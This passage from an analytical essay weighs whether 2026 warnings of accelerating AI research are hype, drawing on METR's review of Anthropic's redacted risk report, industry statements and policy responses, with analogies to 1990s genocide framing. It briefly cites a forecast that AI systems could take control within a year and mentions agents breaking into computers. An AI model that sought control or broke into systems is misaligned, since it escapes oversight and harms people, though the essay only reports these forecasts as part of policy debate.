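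Rivalry with China does not depend on anyone's motives. An American law cannot make a Chinese laboratory slow down, and a government that thinks AI will decide military power has a serious reason not to restrain its own companies. The people issuing the warnings accept much of this. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Lifland and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same rivalry, because they think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself, so an American company that raced ahead might not keep its lead.

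### A rival forecast

A person can reject the warnings without calling anyone dishonest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world much as electricity did, greatly but over decades. They distinguished progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the slow work of changing how people and organisations operate. A hospital or a bank cannot reorganise itself each time a better model comes out, and it has good reasons to be careful.

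Most of METR's evidence concerns the first of these stages. A company could double how fast its models improve on tests while hospitals and banks kept adopting AI at about the same speed. Lorica (2026) also says, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. But slow adoption in hospitals is less reassuring about research inside an AI company, where the people building the tools are also the first to use them and need nobody's permission. It also offers little protection against agents that break into other people's computers.

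Narayanan and Kapoor still supported government action to make societies more resilient, with better defences against misuse and stronger institutions. They opposed policies that would concentrate AI in a few hands, and they distrusted drastic measures that would do harm if the forecasts of superintelligence were wrong.

### What each description recommends

Applying the four-step reasoning about ancient hatreds to these accounts shows how little they have in common.

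| | Hype | Ordinary competition | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Companies exaggerate to raise money and win influence | Rivalry between firms and between states | Methods improve quickly, but people adopt them slowly |
| Blame | The executives who issue the warnings | Nobody in particular, or the rival who would not stop | Whoever builds or uses a system carelessly |
| Forecast | The predicted danger will not come, or not soon | Whoever slows down will lose, and the race will go on | Large changes over decades, with time to adjust |
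| Remedy | Ignore the warnings, or restrain the companies | Go faster, perhaps with voluntary standards | Build up defences and regulate particular uses |
| Does it recommend waiting? | In Trump's version, but not in Green's or Karpf's | Yes, as far as slowing down is concerned | No, though it counsels against drastic steps |

The description of AI acceleration as ordinary competition most resembles the ancient-hatreds account of mass violence. It attributes events to a force that no single person controls, spreads responsibility among all the participants, and implies that the contest will continue whatever outsiders do. Voluntary standards then appeal to governments much as aid convoys did in Bosnia, because a government can adopt them without confronting anyone.

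A handful of companies train the most capable models, and named executives decide when to start a training run and how much of the research to hand over to AI, so a regulator would know whom to inspect. Amodei likewise writes in his November essay that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. But he also cites the race with authoritarian states to explain why his company cannot stop. President Bush similarly combined the two kinds of explanation in August 1992, when he condemned deliberate murder and, a paragraph later, age-old animosities.

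Competition explains the AI companies' behaviour better than ancient hatreds explained the violence in Yugoslavia, however. Most of the evidence from Yugoslavia counts against the idea that whole peoples were eager to kill each other, while AI companies plainly are competing and would probably continue if one of them dropped out. Foreign diplomats also could not create Balkan hatreds just by believing in them, whereas the belief that AI companies will keep racing can help make itself true, because each company has a reason to continue if it expects the others to. The race might therefore give way to an agreement that the companies could verify, which is what Amodei hopes to get from embedded evaluators.

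People who call warnings of AI acceleration hype doubt that the danger exists, whereas officials who blamed ancient hatreds for the violence in Bosnia or Rwanda admitted that people were dying but doubted that anyone could stop it. Calling the warnings hype is a factual claim, so the useful response is to check whether it is true.

### Sellers, and outsiders with access

The sceptics' best point is that the people issuing the warnings also sell the product, which is a reason to check what they say but doesn't show whether they are right. Sudan's government had an obvious interest in stressing the RSF's crimes, and UN investigators found that the RSF had committed them. The same applies to the critics. Huang sells the chips companies need to race, so he has as much to gain from speed as Amodei has from being thought responsible.

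In August 2026, Anthropic's public claims about AI acceleration were more cautious than its private assessment, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were mainly hype. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report Anthropic published that month with the private version, which METR was able to read. In public, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

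METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. So when Anthropic had to assess itself against a threshold in its own safety policy, it chose the more modest description. A simple wish to impress investors does not easily explain that choice, though the choice does not make the company look candid. Anthropic may have had an interest in sounding powerful in essays and reassuring in risk reports, so readers have reason to be suspicious of both.

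The share sale also created conflicting incentives. Talk of runaway progress might excite buyers, but executives can face lawsuits over false statements in a registration document, so exaggerating there is riskier than in an essay. Lawyers also like to list every conceivable risk in such documents so that nobody can later complain they weren't warned. The statement of 10 November is therefore only moderate evidence. It is also cautiously worded, since it rests on what the company expected to happen.

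METR is a more credible source because it doesn't sell AI models and took no payment from Anthropic for the work, though Anthropic did give it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR had also criticised Anthropic in May, and it seems to have expected less acceleration than it found. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who has long worried about AI, was surprised mainly that they had not expected it, since people inside the companies had been saying much the same for months.

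METR has interests of its own. Amodei names it in his plan as an example of the evaluators he wants companies to admit, so it would gain work and influence if the plan succeeded, and it needs companies' goodwill to get access. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Its figures are also uncertain. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is a measurement error, or other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

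Some evidence comes from outside the company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and checked which curve best predicted data that had been held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research behind it, so the report supports the claim that progress has accelerated but leaves open how much of the acceleration AI itself caused.

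Mowshowitz concedes that the record of publicly available models fits a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for continuing acceleration is much stronger if Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but only the company and people it invites can examine them. In April 1994, officials in Washington likewise had embassy reports that newspaper readers lacked, but survivors and reporters could soon confirm what the diplomats had written.

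The three warnings, which appeared within a week, are also less independent than they seem. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single influence on their new forecast, and Cotra's calculation also starts from it. The warnings are therefore closer to one piece of evidence and two interpretations of it. The same problem arose over Bosnia, where investigators and journalists cited each other.

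The obvious way to reduce the doubt is to let more people see what Anthropic removed. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz agrees. Members could examine the redacted evidence in private, which would address the company's worry about helping its competitors. People who think the warnings are hype should want this at least as much as people who believe them.

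Even full confirmation of METR's estimate would not establish that a catastrophe is coming. METR measured how fast models were improving, and it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Anyone forecasting a catastrophe also has to assume that the acceleration will continue, that safety research will fail to keep up and that the resulting systems will do great harm. The last two assumptions are matters of judgement. On the first, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

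People who take the evidence equally seriously reach different conclusions about these warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz also wants more time, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and worries that some people are overreacting. He advises against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 or that assumes they won't.

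### Do catastrophic stories distract people?

In one version of the hype argument, talk of future catastrophe distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not noticeably reduce their worry about present harms. People were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

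This is fairly strong evidence against the distraction claim for individual opinion, since the samples were much larger than those in most of the experiments on intervention. It has less bearing on governments because legislative time is limited. A committee that spends a day on superintelligence cannot spend it on discrimination, even if its members care about both. Hoes and Gilardi also tested only the effect of warnings, not the effect of dismissing them. A researcher could test whether calling a warning hype makes people less willing to act on it by giving everyone the same account of METR's findings and telling some of them that the company concerned was about to sell shares. Those told about the sale should become more doubtful. If they also became less willing to have an outsider check the evidence, that would be a worse effect than caution.

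### What companies and governments did anyway

The dismissals did not prevent every measure. California already had a law, SB 53, that requires leading developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. On 29 September 2026, the same month he called the fears a hoax, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with six AI companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

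Trump dismissed the danger and then signed an agreement about it, which counts against the idea that descriptions determine policy. Colin Powell did the reverse over Darfur, when he called the violence genocide but ruled out new action. Still, the kind of measure Trump chose fits the description of AI development as competition well. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

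Vance held this view long before METR's evidence was available. In Paris in February 2025, he told other governments that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration had therefore decided against regulation before it could dismiss the warnings of 2026 as hype. That order of events favours the view that the government settled its policy first and later found a description to suit it. The belief in a race may still have been sincere, since Vance was already speaking of AI as something to be won. Historians would need the private papers to tell the difference, as they did for Clinton.

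The companies' behaviour is mixed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, although a slowdown might have preserved Anthropic's lead over their companies. At the end of November OpenAI joined the call for a slower pace without making specific commitments, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. It also delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement.

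Such a delay sets a company back, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But two weeks is a small setback, and a company that is ahead can withstand it more easily than its rivals. Amodei has since proposed that legislation include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Until a legislature adopts such measures, Karpf's question about who should set the pace still applies, because the company can lift the waiting period it imposed.
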